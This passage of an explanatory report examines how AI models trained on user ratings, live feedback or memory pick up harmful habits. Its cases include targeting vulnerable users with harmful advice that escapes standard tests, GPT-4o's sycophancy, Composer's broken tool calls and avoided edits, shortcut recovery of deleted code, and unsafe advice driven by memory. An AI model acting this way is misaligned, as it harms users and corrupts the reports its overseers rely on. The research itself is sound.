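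Some of this behaviour carried over to new settings. The model trained only to give advice also lied about bookings, and simulated users in the booking setting gave it an average rating of 7.68.

### When only 2 percent of users are vulnerable

Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population of simulated users. Only 2 percent gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. The model could read short notes about each user, as it might in a product with a memory feature. The notes described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

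The model learned to give harmful answers to the vulnerable users and ordinary advice to everyone else. Williams and colleagues give the example of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The model suggested looking for the causes of his anger when the notes described him as open to feedback, but told him to shout more often when they described him as easily influenced.

| Model | Average rating from vulnerable users | Average rating from other users |
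|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained on vulnerable users only | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2 percent vulnerable | 6.50 | 7.14 |

These ratings explain why the model learned to tell users apart. Giving everyone harmful answers would have raised its average rating only if more than half of all users were vulnerable. The average rating can also hide the harm. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, it rises from 6.74 to 7.13, which a company would see as a slight improvement in its product, and the vulnerable users account for only 0.04 of the increase.

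When the notes didn't mention gullibility, the model could still learn to identify vulnerable users. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, it did so by an arbitrary trait, such as a preference for red over blue. It made more mistakes when it had to rely on subtle differences in wording or on how a user replied during the conversation. In those cases, about 75 percent of its conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, compared with 20 percent of those with other users.

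User ratings differ from paid annotation in how much information the model has about the rater. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge an answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. An assistant with memory has a good deal of information about the user who rates its answers.

### Tests and safeguards

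Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. The original model scored 0.14 on a test of whether a model changes its answers to match the user's suggestions, where lower is better. The model trained entirely on vulnerable users in the therapy setting scored 0.21, but the one trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored 0.13. Its scores for sycophantic feedback and toxic language were also slightly better than before training. The test questions didn't contain the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour.

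Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round. Even when these made up 75 percent of the training data, they did little to reduce the harm. They did improve the test scores, lowering the first to 0.06 in the therapy setting, so a developer who relied on such tests would conclude that the safeguard had worked.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a simple instruction to spot harm, a longer list of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

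In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by warning one that subtitles at a film festival could be tiring. This behavior is harder to detect because the advice sounds reasonable unless you know that the booking tool has just failed. The filter had access to this information but still let many of these conversations through. In the therapy and political settings, filtering removed most of the obvious harm, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline conversations that remained.

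These experiments show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often real products produce it. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful answers. They acknowledge that some of the situations were unrealistic, since real booking tools sometimes work and risky decisions don't always turn out well. The 2 percent result makes the findings harder to dismiss, because it requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful answers.

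### Whether a few raters can steer a model

A small group of users might also try to change an assistant for everyone by rating strategically. Williams and colleagues mention this as a possible source of bad feedback but don't test it. Their 2 percent result shows a different effect, in which vulnerable users changed how the model treated them but had little effect on the advice others received.

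The risk of manipulation seems to be greater when fewer people normally rate answers. Suppose 1 percent of ordinary users rate an answer on a given day, and so does every member of a coordinated group that makes up 0.1 percent of users. The group then supplies about 9 percent of the ratings. Limiting how much any one source contributes would help. Nie and colleagues cap each AI character at 3 percent of the conversations they select for training, although they do this to keep the data varied rather than to stop manipulation.

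### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of a real assistant trained partly on user ratings is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI describes it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trained its chat models with a mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

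Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's usual checks before release did not stop the release of the sycophantic model. The offline tests generally looked good, and in A/B tests the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to trust the users' response over the testers' impressions.

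The A/B tests were a weak check on this change. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on the ratings whether or not it has become more helpful.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

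The case is good evidence that user ratings can be a harmful reward in a real product and that tests based on users' immediate reactions can miss the harm. It isn't evidence of slow drift, because OpenAI trained one new version, released it as a single update, and noticed the problem within days. The abrupt change probably made the problem easier to notice, and the company had a recent version to go back to. OpenAI also changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment, so it's unclear from this case how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings alone.

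OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some models to volunteers first, and announce even small updates. In an earlier statement, it had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting and using feedback. That would address the cause more directly than better testing, but long-term satisfaction is slower and harder to measure than a button click.

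### A chatbot updated fifteen times

Meta's social chatbot comes closer to continual learning. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions developed from January 2024 to April 2025, eight of them after the public launch. After each release, the team ran another round of RLHF using newly collected conversations. The reward came mainly from annotators' preferences. The team's stated goal was to increase engagement, and seven of the eight public versions did so in week-long A/B tests.

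Version 12 was the exception. Its answers beat the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons scored by a reward model trained on user conversations, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. But they won only 43.7 percent of comparisons scored by a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, and engagement among active users fell by 2.9 percent. Emoji use also rose sharply. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised, and decided to keep future win rates below 65 percent. Because this limit is measured from the previous version, it doesn't cap the total change over successive versions.

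Training conversations can carry a habit from one version of an assistant to the next. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the answers before the reward model scored them, so that it couldn't reward emojis. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this to the earlier turns in the training conversations, whose style the model imitated and amplified. A company that trains on its own chat logs could similarly reinforce flattery that an earlier version introduced.

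Their reward models also went out of date. A model trained on comparisons collected up to September 2024 was right on about 61 percent of live-chat comparisons from its latest batch, but on only 50 to 51 percent of those from later batches, no better than guessing. Retraining it on all the data collected so far restored its accuracy.

Over the 15 versions, the share of answers with positive sentiment rose from about 45 to 60 percent. Nie and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it may be one. But a slow increase in flattery could produce the same rise, and they didn't track sycophancy.

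### Sycophancy across successive releases

So far, newer assistants haven't been consistently more sycophantic than older ones, as we would expect if commercial pressure and user ratings were steadily making them worse. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found all of them sycophantic. The first few were somewhat less so than later ones, but since 2024 there has been only a small upward trend, which could be due to chance.

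Sycophancy also rises and falls between models from the same company. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 to 1.83 and then fell to 1.48 over three generations of Google's Gemini. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found ChatGPT-5 less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o, although it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites Anthropic's own audit, in which the score fell from 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.60 for Opus 5.5 on a scale of 1 to 10.

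These comparisons make a general, steady drift unlikely, but they only weakly test the effects of live ratings. They don't separate models trained on such ratings from models trained in other ways, and companies have been working to reduce sycophancy since the GPT-4o update. The comparisons also use standard prompts, and Williams and colleagues' targeted model passed tests of that kind.

Measurements of the same product can also differ. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025, both run through the developer interface, and found that the balance between desirable and undesirable behaviour had reversed, while results for ChatGPT-4o stayed about the same. Users' memories are no more reliable. One Reddit user in Noshin and colleagues' study recalled the April version of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as sycophantic, which is nearly the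 opposite of OpenAI's account.

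## Coding assistants retrained every few hours

Cursor, a code editor company now part of SpaceX, has updated some of its models several times a day, while Meta usually took weeks between releases of its chatbot. Cursor also trains models on simulated tasks before release, so it offers the closest available comparison of episodic and continual training within one company.

Two of its products have learned from live users. Tab predicts a developer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Composer is an agent that takes a request, then reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes.

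### Simulation first

Composer starts with episodic training. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the training software picks a coding problem, runs a group of attempts in copies of a development environment, and adjusts the weights according to the quality of each solution. The reward covers correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, with extra terms for qualities such as coding style.

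Simulated training can run many attempts at the same task and compare them, which shows whether an attempt was good for a task of that difficulty. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks mentions 16 or 128 attempts in *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview. A live request produces only one attempt and one reaction, and a bad attempt reaches a user instead of just wasting computing time as it would in simulation.

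Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says in the same interview that live training can't replace simulation, because people won't use a poor model and it would get no feedback to learn from. Cursor uses live training to refine a model that is already good.

### Tab and the option of showing nothing

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of Tab's reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

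$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should show it only when $p$ is above 25 percent. The real reward also accounts for the length of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

The learning algorithm estimates how to change the weights $\theta$ from the formula

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big],$$

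where $J$ is the average reward, $s$ is the state of the user's code and $a$ is the model's suggestion. The average is over suggestions from the current model, which is why the method needs on-policy data. After an update, the logged suggestions come from a model that no longer exists, and the team has to deploy the new one to get fresh data. With more than 400 million requests a day, Tab needed 1.5 to 2 hours for each round.

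Reusing data collected before an update can push a change too far. Suppose users reject ten-line suggestions more often than six-line ones, and an update makes suggestions shorter. Training again on the old log would shorten them further, even if users are now content with the length. Data collected after the update would show that length was no longer a problem.

The resulting Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes per request, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$). Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. The new one would make 790, and users would accept about 303. The main benefit is that rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to about 487. Fewer interruptions are an improvement, but the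 acceptance rate alone can't show whether a model writes better code or just attempts less.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an independent version of this loop, built in an open-source editor plug-in. A language model rated the completions from 0 to 10 because there were too few real users. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 4.5 to 6.9 on held-out examples and overtook a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. This shows that learning from one response per request can work. But the same judge apparently supplied both the training reward and the test score, so the experiment can't show whether developers would have preferred the trained model's completions.

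### Composer's five-hour cycle

Each cycle of Composer's live training takes about five hours and begins with software in the editor recording how users respond to the current checkpoint. Jackson and colleagues describe collecting billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) and converting the interactions into rewards. The training system then updates all the model's weights. Engineers run tests on the new checkpoint, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own coding sessions, and deploy it if they find no significant regression.

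That speed keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Live feedback is so noisy that each update needs a large batch, and Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data would raise the risk of reinforcing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. Cursor accepts slightly outdated data in simulated training to keep its processors busy, but Cassano says they sit idle for long periods during live training.

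The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample size, test length or margin of error. The company doesn't publish its full reward, but the first two measures look close to the signals it trains on. If so, the test shows that training raised the proxy with real users, but it is weaker evidence that training improved their software.

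### Broken tool calls

Composer acts by making tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. The training pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward.

To illustrate the incentive, suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1, a discarded example earns 0, and the model succeeds with probability $p$.

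$$\text{genuine attempt: } p - (1-p) = 2p - 1, \qquad \text{broken call: } 0.$$

The broken call has a higher expected reward than a genuine attempt whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.2$, a genuine attempt has an expected reward of −0.6. The company fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If each then earns a reward of −1, a genuine attempt is better at any $p$ above zero.

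A discarded example can't reinforce anything directly, so the behaviour probably spread indirectly. When genuine attempts at hard tasks fail, training makes them less likely. Probabilities must add up to one, so whatever else the model might do in that situation becomes more likely, including a broken call. An engineer who inspected only the training data would have missed the broken calls, because the filter had removed them all, but the number of discarded records would have been evidence of them.

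### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it incurred no penalty for code it hadn't written. Suppose again that a good edit earns 1 and a bad one costs 1, and let $q$ be the chance that the edit is good:

$$\text{edit: } 2q - 1, \qquad \text{question: } 0.$$

This resembles Tab's reward, where showing nothing is often the right choice. But a Composer user has asked for a change, and a needless question delays it. If that delay has a value of −0.4 to the user, an edit is better for the user whenever $q$ is above 0.3, but the proxy reward favours a question until $q$ reaches 0.5. When a request is ambiguous, a question may well be worth the delay, so penalising every question would encourage the model to make edits when it should ask.

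In this simple version, edits would stop declining once the only ones left were more likely to succeed than fail. At Cursor, the incentive to edit less never reversed, because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function, and editing rates would have fallen precipitously if nobody had intervened. They don't explain the quirk, but scoring each edit against the average of recent edits, while still scoring questions 0, could produce such a decline. If three equally common kinds of edit succeed 90, 70 and 50 percent of the time, the average is 70 percent, so the riskiest kind scores below zero and the model asks questions instead. The average of the remaining two is 80 percent, so the 70 percent kind now scores below zero too, and the model eventually makes only the safest edits.

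Frequent updates can make such a decline hard to see from one update to the next. If each five-hour update lowered the editing rate by half a percent, the rate would fall by 16 percent after a week and by about half after a month.

The company caught the decline by monitoring the editing rate, then changed the reward to stabilise it. The share of edits that users keep could have been misleading. Suppose 80 of 100 requests are easy and users keep 90 percent of those edits, while the other 20 are risky and users keep 40 percent. Users then keep 80 of the 100 edits. If the model asks questions instead of making the risky edits, users keep 72 of 80. The share rises from 80 to 90 percent, even though users get eight fewer edits that they keep. Dissatisfied follow-ups might reveal the problem, but only if the questions annoy users enough to make them complain.

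One of Cursor's offline tests, for "eager editing", checks that the model doesn't edit code when a user has only asked a question. A model that edits too rarely could do very well on this test. Cursor also tests how the model handles ambiguous requests, which would be more likely to expose the hack of editing too rarely.

### What the simulated hacks exploited

Composer's simulated training produced a different kind of hack. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, according to its post *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and Composer must write it again. Composer is rewarded for passing the program's existing tests.

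As the model improved, it found ways to recover missing information instead of working it out. In one case it used a leftover cache file to reconstruct part of the deleted code, and in another it recovered the details of an outside library from compiled files. Engineers discovered both cases using AI monitoring agents. Composer 2 had also learned unwanted behaviors in simulation, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using no tool except the terminal. The company added rewards to counter these behaviors.

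| | Simulated training | Live training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per request | Many, for example 16 or 128 | One |
| Source of the reward | Tests and other programmed checks | Users' reactions, as logged and converted |
| Reported hacks | Recovering information from leftover files | Breaking tool calls; asking instead of editing |
| Weakness exploited | The task let the model find what it was meant to work out | The pipeline dropped failures, or assigned no blame for missing work |

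The simulated hacks depended on a poorly sealed task and a checker that tested only the result, while the live hacks depended on how the company filtered its records and assigned credit for an outcome. This difference follows from where each reward comes from, but it isn't absolute, since a simulated pipeline could also discard invalid calls. A handful of cases from one company can't show how common each kind is.

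Assigning credit is difficult in simulation too. An attempt can include hundreds of tool calls, so one bad call hardly affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the mistake and trained the model to respond without the hint as it would have with it. This penalises a specific error even when the attempt succeeds.

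Habits learned in simulation may also persist after release. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested frontier coding models on hard problems in environments built to resist cheating, and nearly all still tried to obtain the answer instead of deriving it. The paper attributes this to shortcuts learned in training environments that leaked answers. Cassano says that a model can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated and behaves differently in it. In Composer's live cycle, a checkpoint might therefore behave differently in tests than with users, because CursorBench runs on the same infrastructure as the simulated training.

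### Other companies' coding tools

Cursor is reporting on its own product and promoting live training, and it describes only hacks that it found and fixed. Other companies' accounts have the same limitations, but they confirm some of the pressures toward reward hacking.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that the company originally tuned its Copilot assistant to maximise acceptance rate. GitHub realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so it also began to optimise for the number of characters that users accept and keep. An early version trained with reinforcement learning then produced overly long completions with too many comments. GitHub calls this reward hacking and added penalties for unnecessary comments. A reward based on retained characters could encourage such padding, though GitHub doesn't say that this was the cause.

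GitHub trains next edit suggestions, a product similar to Tab, on a much slower schedule. A large language model grades the suggestions during training, staff try the candidate models, and the most promising go to A/B tests. GitHub trains dozens of candidates a month but describes only three major updates in the product's first year. It rejected nearly thirty candidates over one summer before releasing the November update.

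| Measure | April update | May update | November update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | +17.9% | −18.8% | −24.5% |
| Acceptance rate | +10.0% | +23.2% | +26.5% |
| Suggestions hidden by users | −17.5% | −20.0% | −25.6% |

If these are relative changes, the May update left the number of accepted suggestions almost unchanged, and the November update lowered it by about 4 percent. The acceptance rate rose partly because the model made fewer suggestions, as with Tab, so this can happen without live training. The slow schedule gives people more chances to reject a model but doesn't correct a flawed measure.

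Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE-Check*, describe a way to learn from users' behaviour without training the model during live use. Their bug-finding model trains in a copy of the product's environment. They measured how soon staff trying an early version switched to something else, and used those times to set a penalty for slow answers. When they trained for accuracy and speed together from the start, the model tended to become very fast but miss real bugs. Training for accuracy first and adding the penalty later worked better. Here, too, rewarding the model based on users' patience encouraged superficial work, but the engineers could discover this before release.

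### Whether users' objections correct the learner

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, whereas live users are trying to get work done and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

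That last claim is true, but it assumes that the reward captures what users want, and reward hacking occurs when it doesn't. Their cases also give the argument limited support. Monitoring caught the falling editing rate, and they don't say how they discovered the broken tool calls. In both cases the pipeline failed to turn a disappointing result into a lower reward. Even if a broken call had annoyed a user, the filter would have discarded the example. Users' objections can help engineers who look for them, but they correct the model automatically only if they affect the reward.

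Behdin and colleagues defend continual deployment on different grounds. They argue that thorough testing doesn't guarantee a fixed policy's safety, because the world will change after the tests. Fixed policies then "either degrade unsafely or require human intervention", and intervention has its own risks. In their simulation of a pendulum whose joint gradually rusts, a fixed controller eventually fails, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance. For Tab, they point to unfamiliar code, new libraries and changing preferences. A frozen assistant might keep recommending a library function after the library's developers had found it insecure.

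This is a good argument against leaving a coding model unchanged for years, but a weaker one for updating it every few hours, because GitHub's slower releases can also cover new libraries. The pendulum also has an accurate reward, whereas GitHub's experience suggests that acceptance of suggestions may be less reliable than Behdin and colleagues assume. They do recommend continuous checks and a fallback policy in case the learner behaves badly. No published test compares a frozen Composer with a continually updated one over several months, so it isn't known which would serve users better.

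Users object only to failures they notice, which is the main weakness in relying on them. OpenAI's users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but flattery is visible in the answer. A missing security check may do no harm until somebody attacks the program. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which leaves little time for such a flaw to emerge.

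Suppose a careful edit succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise fails visibly, while a shortcut always appears to work but contains a hidden flaw. Users notice the flaw in time with probability $v$. If an edit earns 1 when nobody objects and costs 1 when somebody does, the expected rewards are

$$\text{careful edit: } 2s - 1, \qquad \text{shortcut: } 1 - 2v.$$

The shortcut earns more reward than a careful edit whenever $v < 1 - s$, where $s$ is the share of careful edits that succeed and $v$ is the share of hidden flaws that users notice within the hour. If careful edits succeed 80 percent of the time, users must notice at least 20 percent of the hidden flaws to remove the advantage. Users probably notice that many when the flaw stops the code from running, but they may not when it creates a security hole or makes the code hard to maintain.

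Learning from users' corrections has the same weakness. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, trained a code-completion model at the Chinese company Tencent on the code developers finally left in their files, rather than on whether they accepted a suggestion. The software marks the code before and after the cursor, waits until the developer moves on, and treats whatever is then between the marks as the right answer. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. This training target doesn't reward avoiding a task, so neither of Composer's live hacks would work. But Dong and colleagues assume that because developers are responsible for the result, they will correct the model's mistakes. If a developer overlooks a mistake, the next version learns it as correct code.

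Longer tasks will change what users can notice. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours, making feedback rarer but clearer because users will judge a finished result. That result is easier to test than a single edit, but it also contains far more code, and a user who checks only that the program runs will read less of it.

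## Agents that learn through memory and context

Cursor changes Composer's weights every few hours, but an agent can also change its behaviour while its weights stay frozen. A language model's output depends on its context, all the text it receives before answering. If software adds notes about earlier tasks to the context, the model may act differently on the next task.

Let $\theta$ be the frozen weights, $x_t$ the request at step $t$ and $m_t$ the contents of the agent's memory. The agent chooses an action $a_t$ and receives feedback $r_t$, and the software then updates the memory:

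$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t, m_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = f(m_t, x_t, a_t, r_t).$$

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general version, in which feedback can also change the agent's tools, workflow or weights. If the feedback is a proxy reward, the agent's memory fills with whatever raised that reward.

### Reward hacking within one conversation

The simplest case needs no stored memory. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues had a language model improve 23 college application essays. One copy of the model acted as author and another as judge, both with the same written rubric. The judge scored and criticised each draft, the author rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. People with humanities backgrounds then scored every draft separately.

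With GPT-3.5 as both author and judge, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. A second judge, identical except that it saw each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation therefore came from the shared history, not simply from using a model as judge. When author and judge saw different amounts of history, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 inflated its scores less.

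This is in-context reward hacking. It also appeared in concurrent work by Alexander Pan and colleagues, where repeatedly rewriting tweets made them more engaging to simulated readers but also more toxic. In both experiments, the model refines an output, so the process ends when the text is finished. An agent can also use feedback to refine its policy, so that what worked on one task changes how it handles the next. This can continue for as long as the agent keeps its context or memory.

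Code-writing agents depend heavily on feedback from tests, and the tests may be wrong. *COBALT* swapped the expected answers of two tests in each of 184 programming problems, so that no correct program could pass either test. The model saw one failing test per turn and could revise its program, while hidden, correct tests measured how well the program really worked. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse after revising. Claude's results kept getting worse over eight turns, although they had kept improving when the tests it saw were correct.

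Most of the models seldom wrote the wrong answer directly into the program. More often, they treated their first reading of the problem as mistaken and solved a different one. They may have been misled rather than cheating, but either way the program came closer to passing the visible tests and moved further from what the user asked for.

Earlier training affects how easily this happens. One 8-billion-parameter model had 229 hacking turns before reinforcement learning on code and 855 after it. Adding examples with faulty tests to the training data reduced the number to 85, but the model did slightly worse on a separate benchmark with correct tests.

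### How a shortcut becomes a habit

Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that started with an empty memory. One copy of a language model played the customers, and another played the agent, which chose an action such as explaining a policy, arranging an exchange or giving a refund. An evaluator then rated the response. The software stored the request, the action and the rating, and retrieved relevant cases when a similar request arrived.

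The simulation ran for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave the agent ten test requests every ten rounds. Its rate of unsafe responses was steady until round 60, when it rose abruptly. Based on the logs, the likely cause was a refund the agent gave between rounds 50 and 60. The customer's request was unreasonable, but the agent received a high rating for granting it and then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. Every later refund that pleased a customer would add another success to the agent's memory and make the next refund more likely.

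In a medical example, the researchers wrote the memory themselves and counted a rating of 90 or more out of 100 as a success. The memory listed a success rate of 99 percent for reassuring the user and 1 percent for recommending an immediate trip to the emergency room. One recorded failure involved a user who had gone to hospital with chest tightness, learned that it was a panic attack, and left a furious review. When a new user reported having been shot in the chest, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended rest, deep breathing and water, citing the success rates as justification.

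The agent compared $P(\text{high rating} \mid a)$ for each action $a$, but it needed $P(\text{good outcome} \mid a, x)$ for the user's actual situation $x$. Even if ratings measured health perfectly, the first quantity would be misleading. If 95 percent of past users had minor complaints, reassurance would have served at least 95 percent of past users well, but that record would not show whether it helps someone with a gunshot wound. Shao and colleagues add that people seriously harmed by false reassurance may never leave a rating, which would make reassurance look even better.

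### Forty cases with misleading memories

The medical example is one of 40 cases covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent saw a memory of past success rates, along with three successful and three failed interactions, and then handled a new request. Across the seven models that Shao and colleagues tested, an average of 71.8 percent of responses were unsafe with the memory, and none were unsafe without it.

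Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the test on 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They also tried a prompt meant to make the agents more careful. Averaging their results over the 11 models gives these rates of unsafe responses:

| Area | No memory | Misleading memory | Memory and cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
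| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any area, so a strong model can resist a misleading memory. The other ten gave unsafe responses in at least 90 percent of the customer-service cases. The sales cases are a poor test of memory, because many models failed them even without a memory.

The prompt's effect varied by model and domain. It reduced GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales from 100 percent to zero but left them at 100 percent in customer service, and two other models did worse in sales with it. In Shao and colleagues' own test, telling agents to treat memories as references and decide independently lowered the average from 71.8 to 51.4 percent.

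These cases are very different from ordinary use. The researchers wrote the memories so that the wrong action had a nearly perfect record, and they told the agent that success meant a high rating. A real company's records would be more mixed, and its instructions would probably forbid unrequested refunds. The cases measure what a model does with a badly misleading memory, but not how often an agent would acquire one. The customer service simulation is better evidence of this, though it covers only one scenario and one model.

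Memory can also help when the feedback is accurate, as it did for the bank agent that Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem tested.

### Useful lessons in the wrong place

Memory can make an agent less safe even if nobody rewarded it for unsafe behavior. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on the 480-billion-parameter model Qwen3-Coder, work through 50 software problems three times and record the strategies that helped. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with those strategies in its context. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The remaining quarter of its responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

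The memory came from ordinary programming, so it may have pushed the model towards completing whatever task it received. But the researchers also replaced the agent's one-line prompt with one that encouraged it to learn from successful tasks, so the test can't separate the effect of the memories from that of the encouragement. A reminder to treat the memories only as references raised refusals to 66.9 percent and lowered successful attacks to 13.1 percent.

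*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied such side effects more systematically. The benchmark simulates a personal assistant with 89 files of a fictional person's emails, appointments, finances, health records and other data. Each of its 48 sequences has five ordinary tasks followed by five safety tests.

During the ordinary tasks, a judge tells the agent how well it completed the task, and the agent can try up to three times. The agent writes down what it learned, then turns some of those lessons into lasting changes to its standing instructions, memory procedures or tools. In each run, it can change only one of these. The agent never sees its safety scores, so completion is the proxy reward, while the true objective also includes safety. For the safety tests, the researchers switch off further changes and compare the agent with one that has never changed itself. Every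 safety test has a safe way to complete it.

The researchers used three models: Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. On the 720 safety tests, the agents that had changed themselves completed 47.2 percent of the tasks, compared with 35.7 percent for the unchanged agents. But they also behaved unsafely in 43.9 percent of the tests, and the unchanged agents in none. The failure rate was 60.8 percent for Kimi, 40.8 percent for Grok and 30.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. It also depended on what the agent could change:

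| What the agent could change | Unsafe | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | 38.8% | A new rule for "all future" tasks overrode an earlier safety rule |
| Memory procedures | 37.1% | An update lost the record of when or where information applied |
| Tools and skills | 55.8% | A procedure written for one task ran in an unsuitable setting |

In one case, an agent wrote a tool that removed private details only if the caller asked it to. Other agents combined information from different parts of the user's life for one task and then made this a general rule. Agents also failed by stating guesses as facts and skipping a required confirmation.

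The contrast between 43.9 percent and zero results largely from how Das and colleagues chose the tests. They kept tests that the unchanged agent had passed, then rewrote them up to five times to find versions that only the changed agent would fail. Language-model judges decided whether a failure came from an earlier change. Across all 3,435 versions they tried, the changed agents failed 32.2 percent and the unchanged agents 24.3 percent. This comparison is fairer, but it still comes from a search for failures, so it doesn't estimate how often a real assistant would behave unsafely.

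An agent can also become safer by rewriting its own instructions. Liu and colleagues let agents built on the open-source framework OpenClaw spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and allowed them to rewrite their core instructions during that time. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tested them with 30 attempts to hijack an agent through hidden text on web pages. The attacks succeeded less often against every model. The largest drop was from 53 to 33 percent, but for two models the difference was a single attack. The improvement probably came from the forum's many posts about security, so a forum with different content, such as posts about pleasing customers, might have had a different effect.

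### Cheating that spreads between agents

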